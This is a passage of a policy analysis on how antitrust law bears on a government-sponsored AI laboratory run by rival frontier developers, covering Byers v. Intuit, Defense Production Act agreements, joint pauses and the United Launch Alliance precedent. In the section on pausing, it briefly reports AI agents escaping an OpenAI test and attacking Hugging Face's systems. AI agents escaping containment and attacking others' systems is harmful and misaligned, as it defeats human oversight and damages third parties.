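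Just Security gives distillation as a more concrete example. Chinese companies have used it to copy American models, and to stop them, American developers would have to compare suspicious accounts and patterns of use. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, testified that because of antitrust concerns, its members had been cautious even in discussing how to spot such copying and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security also says that a formal opinion from either agency often takes months, and that even favorable guidance would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

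In July 2026 two senators and two representatives introduced a bill to protect cooperation on serious AI security risks. Companies using it would have to prove that they had acted in good faith. The Just Security article was written by people at the Law Reform Institute who had drafted an earlier proposal and advised the bill's sponsors, so they were not neutral. Senators had also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

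Antitrust officials from both parties doubt that the companies need special treatment. Ferguson said asking for regulation and an exemption together "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern and said none had asked for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

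The companies' conduct weakens the claim that the law prevents them from cooperating. OpenAI's head of global policy said in September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites an April report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against copying, which seems to conflict with Just Security's statement that American companies are not doing so. Perhaps, as Meserole's testimony implies, they share warnings but do not respond jointly. If so, legal uncertainty would limit their cooperation without preventing it, and commercial rivalry may also explain some of their caution.

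Market concentration is the better reason to apply antitrust law strictly. Felstead himself cites research by RAND, a policy institute, that finds signs of natural monopoly in the market for large AI models, meaning one supplier might serve it more cheaply than several. If a few developers wrote the safety tests together, they could design them to suit their own models. As aicentral points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can go on sale. Smaller developers outside a public laboratory would have particular reason to worry if passing its tests became a condition of selling to the government.

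The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about the issue in November. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One objected to any approach that let officials excuse harm to competition on public safety grounds, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court held that this was no defense.

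Lawyers for an AI consortium would therefore do better to argue that the laboratory would produce a model, or a set of tests, that no member would produce alone. A court can weigh that benefit to competition under the rule of reason. The sponsoring agency would need much the same evidence to create the laboratory, because it must show that existing sources cannot effectively meet its need.

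## How far government sponsorship protects the members from antitrust suits

A federal contract gives no general exemption from antitrust law, even if the government asks rival AI companies to run the laboratory. Subpart 9.6 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation has long let companies bid as a joint venture or another kind of team, but it states that it does not authorize any arrangement that violates the antitrust statutes. Even if an agency chose the joint company, approved its members and repaid its costs, a customer or competitor could still claim that the members had used it to restrain trade.

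The members would have better protection for particular conduct that the government had directed, approved or ordered.

### The tax-software companies and the IRS

A consortium of rivals won this kind of protection in *Byers v. Intuit, Inc.* (2010), decided by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. In 1998 Congress set a goal of having at least 80 percent of tax returns filed electronically by 2007, and told the tax authority, the IRS, to work with private companies to reach it. In October 2002 the IRS made an agreement with Free File Alliance, a limited liability company whose members sold tax software. The members promised free electronic filing to at least 60 percent of taxpayers.

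The first agreement did not cap the free service. The 2005 renewal restricted it to the 70 percent of taxpayers with the lowest incomes and barred any single company from offering it to more than half of all taxpayers. Taxpayers sued the alliance, Intuit and an H&R Block subsidiary, arguing that the rivals had agreed to restrict free filing and that customers paid higher prices as a result. The trial court found that the caps restricted competition in violation of the Sherman Act, but it dismissed the claim because the IRS had required the caps.

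The appeals court agreed. It held that companies have implied immunity for anticompetitive conduct under an agreement with a federal agency if the agency is following a clearly defined policy or program and the companies act at its direction or with its consent. The immunity applied even though preparing tax returns is a private business. The appeals courts that cover California and New York had earlier protected an airport duty-free seller and a manager of internet domain names on similar grounds.

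The immunity covered only what the companies did under the ceilings. They still set their own prices for paid services, and a private deal to fix those prices would presumably have had no protection. Immunity also fails if the companies "insisted" on a restriction that "hindered" the agency, an exception from a 1973 Supreme Court case about the Otter Tail Power Company.

The evidence on that exception conflicted. A report by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes supported both points, and the taxpayers said that use of the program fell 23 percent in the year after the change. The IRS replied that it had wanted to serve a limited group with simple returns and that the program had done so successfully. Its lawyer said the income limit kept the alliance viable. The court treated the agency's official position as conclusive and ended the case without a trial.

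An AI consortium could rely on *Byers* to defend a restriction that its sponsor had put in the contract, such as a ban on using the laboratory's government data in commercial models, but not a side agreement about release dates. A statute also directed the IRS to cooperate with the industry, and an agency with authority only to sponsor research would have a weaker basis for directing what the members sold elsewhere. The court accepted the IRS's account of who wanted the ceilings, so the members would depend on officials to give a helpful account years later, perhaps under another president.

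### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 offers firmer protection, because Congress wrote it for companies that cooperate at the government's request. The U.S. Code's *Title 50* sets out the procedure:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. A Senate-confirmed official can take over from there, but must consult the attorney general and the FTC at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the attorney general's approval to do so.
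2. The official issues rules for making agreements and chairs the meetings that draft them. The attorney general and the FTC's chairman attend or send delegates. The government announces each meeting at least seven days ahead, and outsiders may attend unless the subject falls under an exemption, such as the one for classified matters. Both antitrust agencies receive a full transcript.
3. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must find that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor the absence of one could reasonably achieve the purpose, and must publish that finding.
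4. Once the agreement is in effect, a federal employee attends the meetings held to carry it out. The companies keep records that officials can inspect, and both antitrust agencies monitor the effects on competition.
5. The agreement expires after five years unless the officials repeat their findings. The attorney general or the official in charge can change or end it at any time.

A company sued or prosecuted under federal antitrust law, or a similar state law, can then use the agreement as a defense. It must prove that its conduct fell within the agreement, that it followed the rules and that the government actively supervised the arrangement. The defense fails if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. Plaintiffs can still sue, so a company might have to spend money in court to prove that it was protected.

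The Act is in force in early December 2026, but most of it is about to expire. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* lists defense production among the programs that the final law extended. Section 708 is one of the few provisions with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A House committee voted 41–0 in April to renew the expiring provisions until 2031, but the bill had no Senate counterpart by August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

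### The nuclear-fuel consortium

Agencies have used section 708 mostly to respond to emergencies and secure supplies. Since the 1990s, the Maritime Administration has had agreements with shipping companies to provide vessels for military needs, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency made one for medical supplies in August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The Department of Energy, which sponsors most of the national laboratories, now has a Defense Production Act consortium too. An executive order of May 23, 2025 told the department to seek agreements with nuclear companies, and it held the first consortium meeting on October 23. Membership is free and open to any US company that makes, processes or uses nuclear fuel, wherever its ultimate owner is, but the department must approve each member. The Justice Department made the finding required for approval on December 12, less than seven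 months after the order, according to its *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2025).

In April 2026, the Justice Department approved a revised voluntary agreement for the Department of Energy's nuclear fuel consortium. It called the protection a "limited antitrust defense" in *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium’s Updated Voluntary*. According to the Justice Department's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026), one committee covers mining, conversion and enrichment, another covers fuel fabrication, recycling and reactors, and a third covers workers, supply chains and finance. The Department of Energy (2026) said the consortium represented more than 90 companies and would work in 60-day sprints toward goals for 2033, including a cost-competitive domestic fuel supply.

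An AI laboratory could probably meet the national-defense requirement, especially after the cryptography discoveries of 2026. Other parts of section 708 would fit it less well:

- **Membership.** Participants must be reasonably representative of their industry. More than 90 nuclear companies easily meet that test, but two or three AI developers might not, and those left out would object.
- **Need.** The attorney general would have to find that nothing less anticompetitive would work. That would be easier for a laboratory that tested models than for one that trained them jointly, because the government could ask why it did not simply hire one developer.
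- **Supervision.** A federal employee could sit in on board meetings. But if researchers from rival companies met every day to carry out the agreement, the rules on notice and attendance could apply to those meetings too. The agreement would have to separate ordinary laboratory work from decisions that affected competition.
- **Duration.** A laboratory contract that ran for 20 years would need three renewals of the agreement. If the attorney general ended it early, the members would lose the defense for anything they did afterward, while Livermore's terms would still prevent them from leaving the joint company without one another's consent.

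The nuclear consortium is a forum for planning, whereas an AI consortium would own and run a company. The nuclear case is good evidence that the Department of Energy can get an agreement approved within months, but it does not show that the same procedure would work for a laboratory's daily operations.

### Letters, statutes and orders

The companies could also ask the Justice Department to state, in a business review letter, how it would respond to a proposed venture. According to Felstead, the department can answer that it does not presently intend to sue, answer that it will sue, or decline to say. Even the first answer covers only the department's present intention, and a later administration could take a different view. Felstead suggests that AI companies may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before.

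| Protection | Speed | Strength | Who could still sue successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Often months | States the Justice Department's present intention | Private plaintiffs, states, the FTC, foreign authorities, and the department itself if it changed its mind |
| Section 708 agreement | Under seven months for nuclear fuel | A defense that the company must prove | Anyone challenging conduct outside the agreement; foreign authorities |
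| Specific statute | Often years | Whatever Congress chooses to protect | Anyone the statute does not bar; foreign authorities |
| Binding federal order | Possibly days, if a law already authorizes it | Obeying the order is not a conspiracy | Anyone challenging conduct the order did not require; foreign authorities |

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a pending AI security bill, is an example of a specific statute. It covers six kinds of risk, including the theft of models by hostile countries, help with weapons of mass destruction, and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or shut down AI. Companies could share information about these risks and, after notifying the Justice Department, coordinate delays in developing or releasing models. They would also need internal controls on how they used what they learned, according to Just Security.

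Its model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress passed 20 months after the antitrust agencies issued guidance on the same subject. That law lapsed during the government shutdown in the fall of 2025 and again in early 2026, and Congress then extended it only until early December, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A laboratory's members would want protection that lasted as long as their contract.

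A government order can work much faster. In 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days, as Just Security recounts. Anthropic could comply without an agreement with its competitors, so section 1 of the Sherman Act did not apply. The Defense Production Act also protects people from damages and penalties for obeying an order issued under it, even if a court later finds the order invalid. But the Act's main ordering power lets the president put government contracts ahead of other work and allocate materials. That power probably does not extend to ordering a company to stop training a commercial model.

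None of these measures would bind foreign authorities. The companies sell in Europe and Britain, where regulators could investigate an agreement even if American law protected it. Felstead suggests further research on foreign exemptions, such as the European Commission's rules for certain agreements between competitors.

### An agreement to slow down

The antitrust risk would be greatest if the members used the laboratory to slow or pause their own commercial development. Anthropic said in a 2026 essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that such a pause might be both the industry's most valuable safety measure and the one most likely to break the law.

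He tests the idea on a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once the danger has been investigated and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on what commits the companies to stop.

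| Version | Commitment | Antitrust risk in Felstead's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | None, only public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | High, because a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output without weighing its benefits |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
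| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None for complying with it |

Pausing alone carries the least legal risk for a company, but it is also the weakest option because the company may lose its place to a competitor. No laboratory paused when an open letter in 2023 asked all of them to stop for six months. Companies do sometimes stop alone after a scare. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on its next model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. But OpenAI was responding to its own accident, and its competitors had no similar reason to stop.

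The terms that would make a joint pause effective would also help an antitrust plaintiff. A company will stop more readily if its rivals have promised to stop and must report failed tests, let others check their compliance, and face penalties for cheating. Such written terms would prove that competitors had agreed to limit their output.

A joint laboratory could serve as the auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but the companies would own the auditor and vote on its board. If the laboratory found that company A's new model could design a pathogen, the board might tell A, B and C to stop work on similar models. B and C could not easily present that order as an independent auditor's decision, because their own representatives on the board would have voted for it. The research-venture act would not protect them either, because it does not cover limits on what members supply outside the venture.

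Even if a court agreed to weigh the pause's benefits, it might not count safety among them. In *Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected safety, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition generally produces better results, so the engineers could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

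Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because a catastrophe could harm vast numbers of people who never bought or sold a model. This is a difference of scale, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer. A court might still be more lenient toward a short pause after a failed test than toward a permanent ban on bidding. But a company would be risking years of litigation and triple damages, and its lawyers might want more than a plausible argument.

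Government direction would improve the companies' position. If the laboratory's sponsor required the pause under a clear statutory program, the companies could claim immunity under *Byers*. Plaintiffs would reply that the companies had insisted on the pause. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX publicly called for a slower pace on September 12, 2026, and AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). But asking for a restriction is not the same as insisting on it, and the plaintiffs would also have to show that the pause had hindered the agency's goals. Still, the agency would be wise to record its own reasons for wanting the pause before signing anything.

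Section 708 might also cover a pause, since its text requires only that an agreement help provide for the national defense. However, the section's title refers to expanding production capacity and supply, and the nuclear-fuel agreement aims to increase output. An attorney general might hesitate to approve an agreement meant to reduce output.

Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. Each company would then be obeying the law, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear. He also thinks this is the least likely solution in the near term.

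### Safety as a cover for collusion

Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies and warns that a protected pause could become a cover for ordinary collusion. Suppose three companies each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model that would mostly take customers from the other two. All three would be better off if none built one, even if the models were safe. By declaring a safety pause, they could together save $30 billion and keep selling their existing models. Customers would lose the better products, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the companies had paused because of danger or to save money.

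The Free File case shows that an official program can protect sellers from competition. The IRS feared that unlimited free filing would drive companies out of business, so it accepted a limit on free filing, which competed with their paid services. The limit may have been sensible, but the taxpayers who lost access to free filing could not get a court to examine whether it was.

The pending AI security bill is meant to reduce this danger. Companies would have to prove that they had acted only to address a covered risk, and the Justice Department could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to make the risk worse. A pause would be easier to defend if it began only after an AI system failed a test run by someone the companies did not control, and ended on a fixed date unless officials renewed it.

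A legal mandate would not fully remove the danger either. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which the Third Circuit described in *Byers* but did not need to apply, competitors can jointly lobby for a law without antitrust liability, even if their aim is to weaken competition. The largest developers could therefore jointly ask Congress for a pause rule with thresholds that suited their own models and stopped those of smaller rivals.

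## What happens to competition when all the capable firms join one operator

If all the capable firms join one consortium, the government could have nobody else to hire, even if the consortium complies with every antitrust law. A laboratory operator has reason to perform well partly because another team could win its contract. NASA recently chose a rival joint venture over the engineering firm KBR, which held a $1.8 billion contract to support the control systems of several spacecraft. KBR's performance scores had fallen, the rival offered lower costs, and KBR's protests failed, according to Washington Technology's *GAO details why KBR lost $1.8B NASA spaceflight contract* (2026).

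The government can credibly threaten to replace the operator only if a second team could bid for the contract. If five companies can train frontier models and a credible bid needs at least two of them, a two-company operator leaves three companies that could form a rival team, while a four-company operator leaves only one, which cannot bid alone. If all five join, they can also demand better terms at the start, because no one will bid against them.

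A university or nonprofit institute might still compete if the laboratory's permanent staff had most of the necessary skills. Those employees would stay under a new operator, as they do at nuclear laboratories, and the operator would mainly supply management. But if the work depended on borrowed researchers and the members' unpublished methods, the members would take both when they left.

### Twenty years at Sandia after one competition

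The threat of competition is already weak at the weapons laboratories. Honeywell's subsidiary won the Sandia contract in December 2016, when NNSA valued it at $2.6 billion a year. NNSA then exercised all five of the contract's option terms at once (NNSA 2022). According to Defense Daily, the agency later posted a justification for extending the contract by up to ten more years without seeking other offers. The extension could be worth about $63.55 billion, or $6.4 billion a year. If it runs its full length, to April 2037, Honeywell will have managed Sandia for 20 years on the basis of one competition.

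NNSA had explained its approach beforehand in *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts*. It would extend a contract or put it out to bid depending on whether competition would bring "meaningful improvement in cost or performance". Six of its eight contracts were due to expire in 2026 and 2027, and the agency feared that so many contests at once would leave bidders short of good managers and take up too much of its leaders' time. So it planned to hold one contest every other year, and had already tentatively scheduled Sandia's next one for fiscal 2036.

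NNSA had applied the same test to Livermore. Its *Justification for Other than Full and Open Competition LLNL MO Contract Extension* (2024) predicted that a competition would bring no meaningful improvement and warned that changing operators would probably raise costs and put the laboratory's work at risk. The extension, estimated at $26.2 billion, runs to September 2032. Such reasons favor almost any incumbent, since changing operators always involves some expense or disruption. They would be even harder to rebut if the incumbent included every frontier AI company.

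Incumbents also lobby to avoid competition. In 2014 the Energy Department's inspector general found that Lockheed Martin, which then ran Sandia National Laboratories, had used taxpayers' money to lobby for a contract extension without competitive bidding. The company and its subsidiary paid a $4.8 million fine.

NNSA still holds competitions for its contracts. *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027* (Bennet, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the agency asked for bids to run the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, though it has kept the current operator until September 2027 while it chooses. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA kills controversial award to manage main weapons production sites* describes how the agency canceled a contract worth up to $28 billion that a Fluor and Amentum joint venture had won, and kept the Bechtel-led incumbent. But when the agency later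 held a separate competition for one of those sites, Pantex, a new team won. The agency could do this because several engineering firms know how to run a weapons plant.

### One contractor for the Space Shuttle

Rockwell and Lockheed Martin, two competitors, formed a joint company called United Space Alliance in 1995. The next year, without holding a competition, NASA gave it a six-year contract worth about $7 billion to do most of the daily work of flying the Space Shuttle. Boeing soon took Rockwell's place by buying its space business.

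NASA remained responsible for safety but relied on the contractor for much of the safety information it needed. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts, the investigation board found that years of staff cuts and outsourcing had deprived NASA of much of the hands-on experience it needed to oversee safety. An agency that sponsored an AI laboratory could lose its expertise in the same way, particularly if its best engineers left for the companies they were supervising.

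United Space Alliance kept the work until the shuttle's last flight in 2011. By then NASA was moving toward buying transport from commercial firms.

NASA later planned a similar arrangement for its largest rocket, the Space Launch System. Boeing makes the rocket's main stages and Northrop Grumman makes its boosters, and the two firms formed a joint company, Deep Space Transport, to produce the whole vehicle. The NASA Office of Inspector General projected that each rocket would cost $2.5 billion under the planned contract. NASA hoped to halve that through staff cuts, more efficient manufacturing and additional customers. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) concluded that the contract, which NASA meant to award without competition, would not reduce the price significantly. That conclusion was a forecast. The two firms also make different parts of the rocket, so combining them removed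 less direct competition than merging AI developers' laboratory work would.

### Why the government accepted a launch monopoly

United Launch Alliance is a closer comparison. In 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin, the only suppliers of medium and heavy launches to the US government, announced that they would combine those businesses. At the time, Lockheed Martin was suing Boeing over its conduct in an earlier Air Force competition, and Boeing had countersued. The two companies agreed to seek a suspension of the case once the deal closed.

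Kovacic, one of the FTC commissioners who approved the deal, describes the review in *Competition Policy Retrospective*. The FTC's investigators considered the deal a merger to monopoly that would probably raise prices and weaken the incentive to improve rockets. Kovacic believes the commission would probably have tried to block it if the Defense Department had not supported it.

The Defense Department accepted most of the FTC's criticism. It agreed that the venture would almost certainly harm competition and found the companies' promised savings of about $150 million a year too small to justify that harm. It supported the deal because it wanted fewer failed launches. Demand had fallen, and two teams were each launching too few rockets to stay in practice. Launch records from 1973 to 2003 suggested that failures became less likely as a team launched more often. A government policy also required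 the department to keep two families of rockets available, so it could not stop buying from one company.

Kovacic thought a court would not have sided with the FTC against the Defense Department on a question of national security. The department could also have created a monopoly itself by awarding all future launches to one company. The commission voted 5–0 to approve the venture, with evident reluctance.

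An AI consortium with a national security sponsor could expect similar deference. The sponsoring agency would then have more say than the antitrust authorities over whether a second capable team survived, even though it might care more about getting the laboratory built than about preserving that team.

The reliability argument would be weaker for AI. Boeing and Lockheed Martin had too few customers to keep two launch teams in practice, whereas frontier AI companies get plenty of practice from their commercial work. The argument would apply better to a narrow task such as training models on classified weapons data, which few teams would ever get to do.

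### The firewall and the officer who watched it

The FTC tried to stop Boeing and Lockheed Martin's launch monopoly from spreading to satellites, which both companies also made, but it did not try to restore competition between them for launches. A rival satellite maker, such as Northrop Grumman, would have to give their joint venture, United Launch Alliance, confidential details of its designs to get a launch. The venture could pass those details to Boeing and Lockheed Martin or offer its owners better launch terms.

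The table compares the main terms of the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007) with similar rules for an AI laboratory that tested other companies' models.

| Rule for United Launch Alliance | Comparable rule for an AI laboratory |
|---|---|
| Serve every satellite maker on equal terms, with a separate team for each one's bid | Test outsiders' models as promptly and fairly as members' models, with separate teams |
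| Use separate premises, computer networks and staff badges | Keep members' employees off the laboratory's testing network |
| Keep owners' employees who see an outsider's secrets off competing bids for at least a year | Keep members' employees who see an outsider's test results off competing sales for at least a year |
| Show outsiders' secrets only to directors who have no management role in the owners' satellite businesses | Show outsiders' test results only to governors who do not manage members' AI products |

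The order also barred Boeing and Lockheed Martin from favoring their own venture when they chose a launch company for a satellite. This protected newcomers to the launch business.

The Defense Department appointed a compliance officer, who had to be a government employee, and the companies could not object to the choice. The officer could interview their staff on three days' notice, inspect their buildings and computer systems, and copy documents. The officer also had to approve certain agreements between the venture and satellite makers, and the Air Force secretary settled disagreements. The companies paid for monitoring, apart from federal employees' salaries, and could not pass the cost back to the Defense Department.

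These powers were necessary because a firm outside the consortium could not see whether its secrets had leaked. Nor, if the laboratory took six weeks to test a member's model and ten weeks to test a competitor's, would the competitor know whether the laboratory had discriminated against it or its model was harder to test. A compliance officer with enough AI expertise could compare the files to find out.

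Northrop Grumman neither supported nor opposed the venture outright. It wanted the same launch prices as the owners, according to *FTC Approves Creation of United Launch Alliance*, and the FTC's reply to Northrop shows that the company was concerned that the order did not fully protect its confidential information. The order protected written information only if the supplier had marked it as proprietary, and the supplier had 30 days to identify anything else in writing. Livermore's non-disclosure agreement has a similar weakness, and outsiders that sent an AI laboratory hundreds of files might forget to mark some.

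The order expired in May 2017, ten years after the FTC issued it, while a laboratory contract can last twenty years. Companies may also ask to be released early. When Northrop Grumman bought the rocket-motor maker Orbital ATK in 2018, it accepted an FTC order that required a firewall and fair supply to its competitors. It has since asked the FTC to set that order aside.

### What changed when SpaceX could bid

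United Launch Alliance met the Defense Department's main goal, making 140 launches without a failure by July 30, 2020. Whether the merger was the reason is less clear, because the department had expected one team to improve through practice, but the Boeing and Lockheed Martin staffs hardly mixed. Tory Bruno, who later ran the company, found two separate groups with duplicate managers and cut a third of the positions on the organization chart. Kovacic concedes that nobody can know whether the two companies would have been equally reliable apart.

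SpaceX became the check on the venture's prices, but it had not yet launched a rocket successfully when the FTC reviewed the deal. Elon Musk met the commissioners and asked them to make sure that SpaceX could compete for government contracts, rather than to block the venture. NASA and the Defense Department promised orally to encourage new suppliers, but the FTC's order did not include that promise.

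NASA did the most to preserve competition. In 2008 it gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station, and larger contracts followed. The Air Force was slower. In 2014 SpaceX protested launch contracts that the Air Force had given to United Launch Alliance without competition, and the Air Force then appears to have opened more contracts to bidding. SpaceX ended United Launch Alliance's monopoly on military launches in 2016, ten years after the FTC approved the venture.

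Prices then fell. SpaceX won its first Air Force launch, of a navigation satellite, for $83 million, about 40 percent less than United Launch Alliance had charged. United Launch Alliance cut the price of its Atlas V rocket by about a third, but in 2018 the basic price was still $109 million, compared with $61 million for SpaceX's Falcon 9. The size of the cut suggests that the government had been paying much more because it had no alternative, although United Launch Alliance also had to pay for reliability and for two families of rockets.

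Kovacic concludes that the FTC made a sound decision. He also says that even an optimist could not have predicted SpaceX's success, and Musk had put the chance of reaching orbit at about one in ten. Another government that relied on a new entrant to restore competition would probably be disappointed.

Replacing one monopoly with several suppliers also takes continued effort. NASA's Office of Inspector General has since warned about the agency's dependence on a single launch provider for the space station.

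### Companies left outside an AI consortium

An AI consortium would close off less of the market than United Launch Alliance did, as long as its members kept selling their own models. An agency dissatisfied with the laboratory could still buy directly from OpenAI or Google. But it could not easily find another team to run the laboratory, and companies outside the consortium would have reason to fear its members.

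Competitors outside the consortium could have trouble getting access to the laboratory. The FTC (2026) acted on a similar concern when Boeing bought Spirit, a supplier to both Boeing and Airbus, because Boeing could have raised the cost or lowered the quality of what Airbus received. An AI laboratory might control large computers, government data and official safety tests. If its owners decided who could use them, they could slow a competitor without openly refusing it access.

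An excluded company could ask to join, but the Livermore agreement requires every member to consent to a new one, so the applicant's closest competitor could keep it out. Admitting every capable company would solve that problem but leave none outside the consortium to compete for the contract.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would have particular trouble with the laboratory's safety tests. A company that keeps its weights private can correct a fault on its own servers or cut off a dangerous user, but an open-weight developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. If the tests required those controls, no open-weight model could pass. The rule might be justified for models with dangerous abilities, but it would also protect the consortium's members from competition with free models.

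These developers could still give the government some bargaining power. An agency could run an open-weight model on its own computers without the consortium's permission, and could even build a classified model from it. But the agency could not learn from the weights alone how to train a successor, so a downloaded model could replace the laboratory's current product more easily than it could replace the consortium as operator.

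A new AI company might find it harder to become an alternative to the consortium than SpaceX did to become an alternative to its established rivals. Musk invested about $100 million of his own money in SpaceX, which would cover little of the cost of frontier training today. The new company would also need an early customer, as SpaceX had in NASA. A government agency is one of the few buyers that could fill that role, but it could not do so if it bought all its AI through the consortium.

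### An advantage in other federal sales

The fee for running the laboratory could be worth less to members than the advantage they gained in competing for other government AI work. They would have staff with security clearances, contacts with officials and early knowledge of what the government needed. Los Alamos and Sandia alone are to lead 13 projects under the Genesis Mission, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026), and other agencies buy AI too.

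For example, the Defense Department might want a model to interpret satellite images. Company A's researchers have spent a year on the laboratory's prototype, while company D, an outsider, has never seen the images. Federal conflict-of-interest rules can require an agency to limit A's advantage or exclude A. But if every leading developer belonged to the consortium, excluding the members would leave the agency without any of the best suppliers. The agency would probably grant exceptions, and D would have to compete against companies that had helped define the job.

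The agency could reduce the gap by giving all bidders the same data and test results. This would be difficult when the data were classified and D had no cleared staff, so the advantage would be largest in contracts where the laboratory's experience was most valuable.

### The case for one operator

Defenders of a single consortium can argue that duplication wastes scarce resources. If the government could afford 300,000 advanced chips, three competing laboratories would have 100,000 each, and none could attempt the largest training run. Each would also need its own secure buildings, managers with security clearances, and safety tests. Contests also take up agency leaders' time, as NNSA has complained.

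The launch industry's experience only partly supports this argument. The Defense Department had good evidence that practice made launches more reliable, but neither it nor the FTC believed the promised savings. United Launch Alliance also kept much of the duplication that the merger was meant to remove. AI companies that joined one laboratory might likewise keep separate teams and managers, especially if each wanted to protect its methods.

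One operator would be easier to supervise in some ways. Officials would have a single set of accounts to audit and a single site to secure, and could concentrate their few AI experts there. Lockheed Martin's chief executive promised a similar benefit in 2005, saying that United Launch Alliance would let the government see all its costs. Kovacic notes that the Defense Department had a mixed record of using such information to control costs, and that commissioners doubted it would do better with a monopoly.

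Supervisors also learn by comparing laboratories. If two laboratories attempt the same task and one spends twice as much, officials have a reason to ask why. With a single AI laboratory, they would have to make a cruder comparison between its model and the ones the consortium's members sell commercially. They could still discover that the laboratory had fallen behind, but they would have to persuade those same members to improve it.

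## Ways to structure the operator so that rivalry does less harm

An agency can use AI companies' skills without making them equal owners of its laboratory. It could put a nonprofit in control and hire the companies as subcontractors, or pay for two laboratories that check each other. It could also limit the laboratory to work in which the companies compete less, or let one company run the laboratory and buy from the rest.

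### A nonprofit in control, with AI companies as subcontractors

A partner can help run a laboratory without owning any of the operator, as Battelle does at Livermore. Under the Lawrence Livermore National Security agreement, Battelle is an "integrated management subcontractor". It assigns managers to develop the laboratory's work for federal agencies other than the Department of Energy. These managers hold posts in the ordinary chain of command, and they must be acceptable to the laboratory's director, who can give them orders. Battelle contributes no capital, and its one governor has no vote.

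Battelle recovers its allowable costs, receives 5 percent of the joint company's profit and bears 5 percent of any loss. It also earns a bonus when the laboratory's work for other agencies exceeds a baseline, originally about $427 million a year. The bonus is 60 percent of the fixed fee on the first $100 million above the baseline, 40 percent on the next $100 million and 20 percent on anything more. The company multiplies the bonus by the ratio of its profit to the total fee it could have earned, which reduces the bonus when the company earns less than the full fee.

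If outside work rises $150 million above the baseline, the growth brings in $2.55 million at the original fee of about 1.7 percent. Battelle's share is 60 percent of $1.7 million plus 40 percent of $0.85 million, or $1.36 million. If the company's profit is 90 percent of the available fee, Battelle gets about $1.22 million.

A university or nonprofit could offer AI companies similar terms, with a bonus for something it can measure, such as a cut in the computing needed to reach a given test score. It would choose the model's design itself, so the companies could not deadlock over the design or trade votes. It could also replace a subcontractor without changing the ownership. Triad's nonprofit owners already work with for-profit firms that own no part of Triad.

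The main weakness is that an AI company with no vote and a small bonus would have little reason to send its best researchers, and the nonprofit might lack the expertise to notice if it didn't. Battelle has more reason to do good work at Livermore because it runs or helps to run several other laboratories, and good work at Livermore strengthens its bids elsewhere.

### Two laboratories that check each other

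The United States has had two laboratories for designing nuclear weapons since 1952, when it founded Livermore partly to compete with Los Alamos. Each laboratory is responsible for particular warheads, and its scientists review the other's assessments. This review became more important after the country stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, because designers could no longer settle a disagreement by detonating a warhead. A second team with its own computer codes may catch an error that the first team has built into all its calculations.

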